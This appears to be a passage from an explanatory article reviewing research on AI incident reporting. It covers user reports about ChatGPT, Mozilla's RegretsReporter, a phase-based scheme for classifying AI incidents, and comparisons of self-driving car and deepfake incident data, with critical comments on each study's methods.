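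Social media posts can serve as informal reports, and Dai, Raji and colleagues also cite a study of posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers found that they could have detected this almost as it happened. The increase shows that the subject deserved attention at the time, but the study had no data on actual use, so it can't establish how many people used ChatGPT this way or whether GPT-4o was the cause. People who already used it for comfort may have become more willing to write about it.

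Collecting data under a set design can give firmer results. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension for YouTube users, gathered evidence that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led to any changes.

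Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that people may flood a reporting system with hostile reports, as they sometimes do with online reviews, or may not use it at all because it is too much trouble. They think the only way to find out is to run real systems. Showing users what others have reported, for instance, might encourage them to take part but would also make their reports less independent.

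### Phases instead of rates

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rising count of recorded AI incidents can mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that the media are paying more attention. Yet news organisations and governments often treat the count as a measure of danger. The paper describes a blog post by the AI Incident Database which stated that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

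One proposal is for experts to assign each type of incident to a phase instead of estimating its exact risk, much as health agencies describe the stage of an epidemic when case counts are incomplete.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, which doesn't prove that there were none |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate for the amount of use |
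| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm, with controls having a visible effect |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with effective controls |

Each phase would call for a different response, from closer monitoring at the start to mandatory reporting or audits once incidents spread.

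Self-driving cars offered a way to check whether media reports are enough to identify the phase. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025. The monthly numbers were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. When the researchers applied the same rules to both sources, the phases matched in 15 per cent of 85 months, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. (They date this period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

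The AI Incident Database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match. Differences in coverage may also explain part of the disagreement, since the 75 incidents seem to include some outside California and some involving Teslas supervised by human drivers. The comparison still gives strong reason not to infer trends from news stories, even for a technology that journalists follow closely.

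California's mileage records also suggest why incident counts mislead. From late 2020 to late 2024, incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while companies drove more miles, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents reflect more driving rather than increasing danger. But the fall was small enough to be due to chance, so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

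The researchers then read the incident reports themselves and identified turning points in California, such as when the company Cruise expanded in 2022 and withdrew in 2023. They argue that a panel of experts could do the same where no mandatory records exist. But they had already analysed California's records and knew how events had turned out, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel without this knowledge would choose the same dates.

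There are no mandatory records of deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub as a proxy for use, and Google searches as a proxy for media attention. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The classification of the later period is less certain than the rise. Under the six-phase rules it would be "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic, unmitigated" because they found no proof that any measure had structurally reduced the risk.

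The same jump appeared when several settings were changed, such as how quickly a tool's popularity fades. This makes the result more reliable but not necessarily valid, because every version relies on the same eight tools. If most people who commit fraud with deepfakes use commercial apps instead, every version has the same error.
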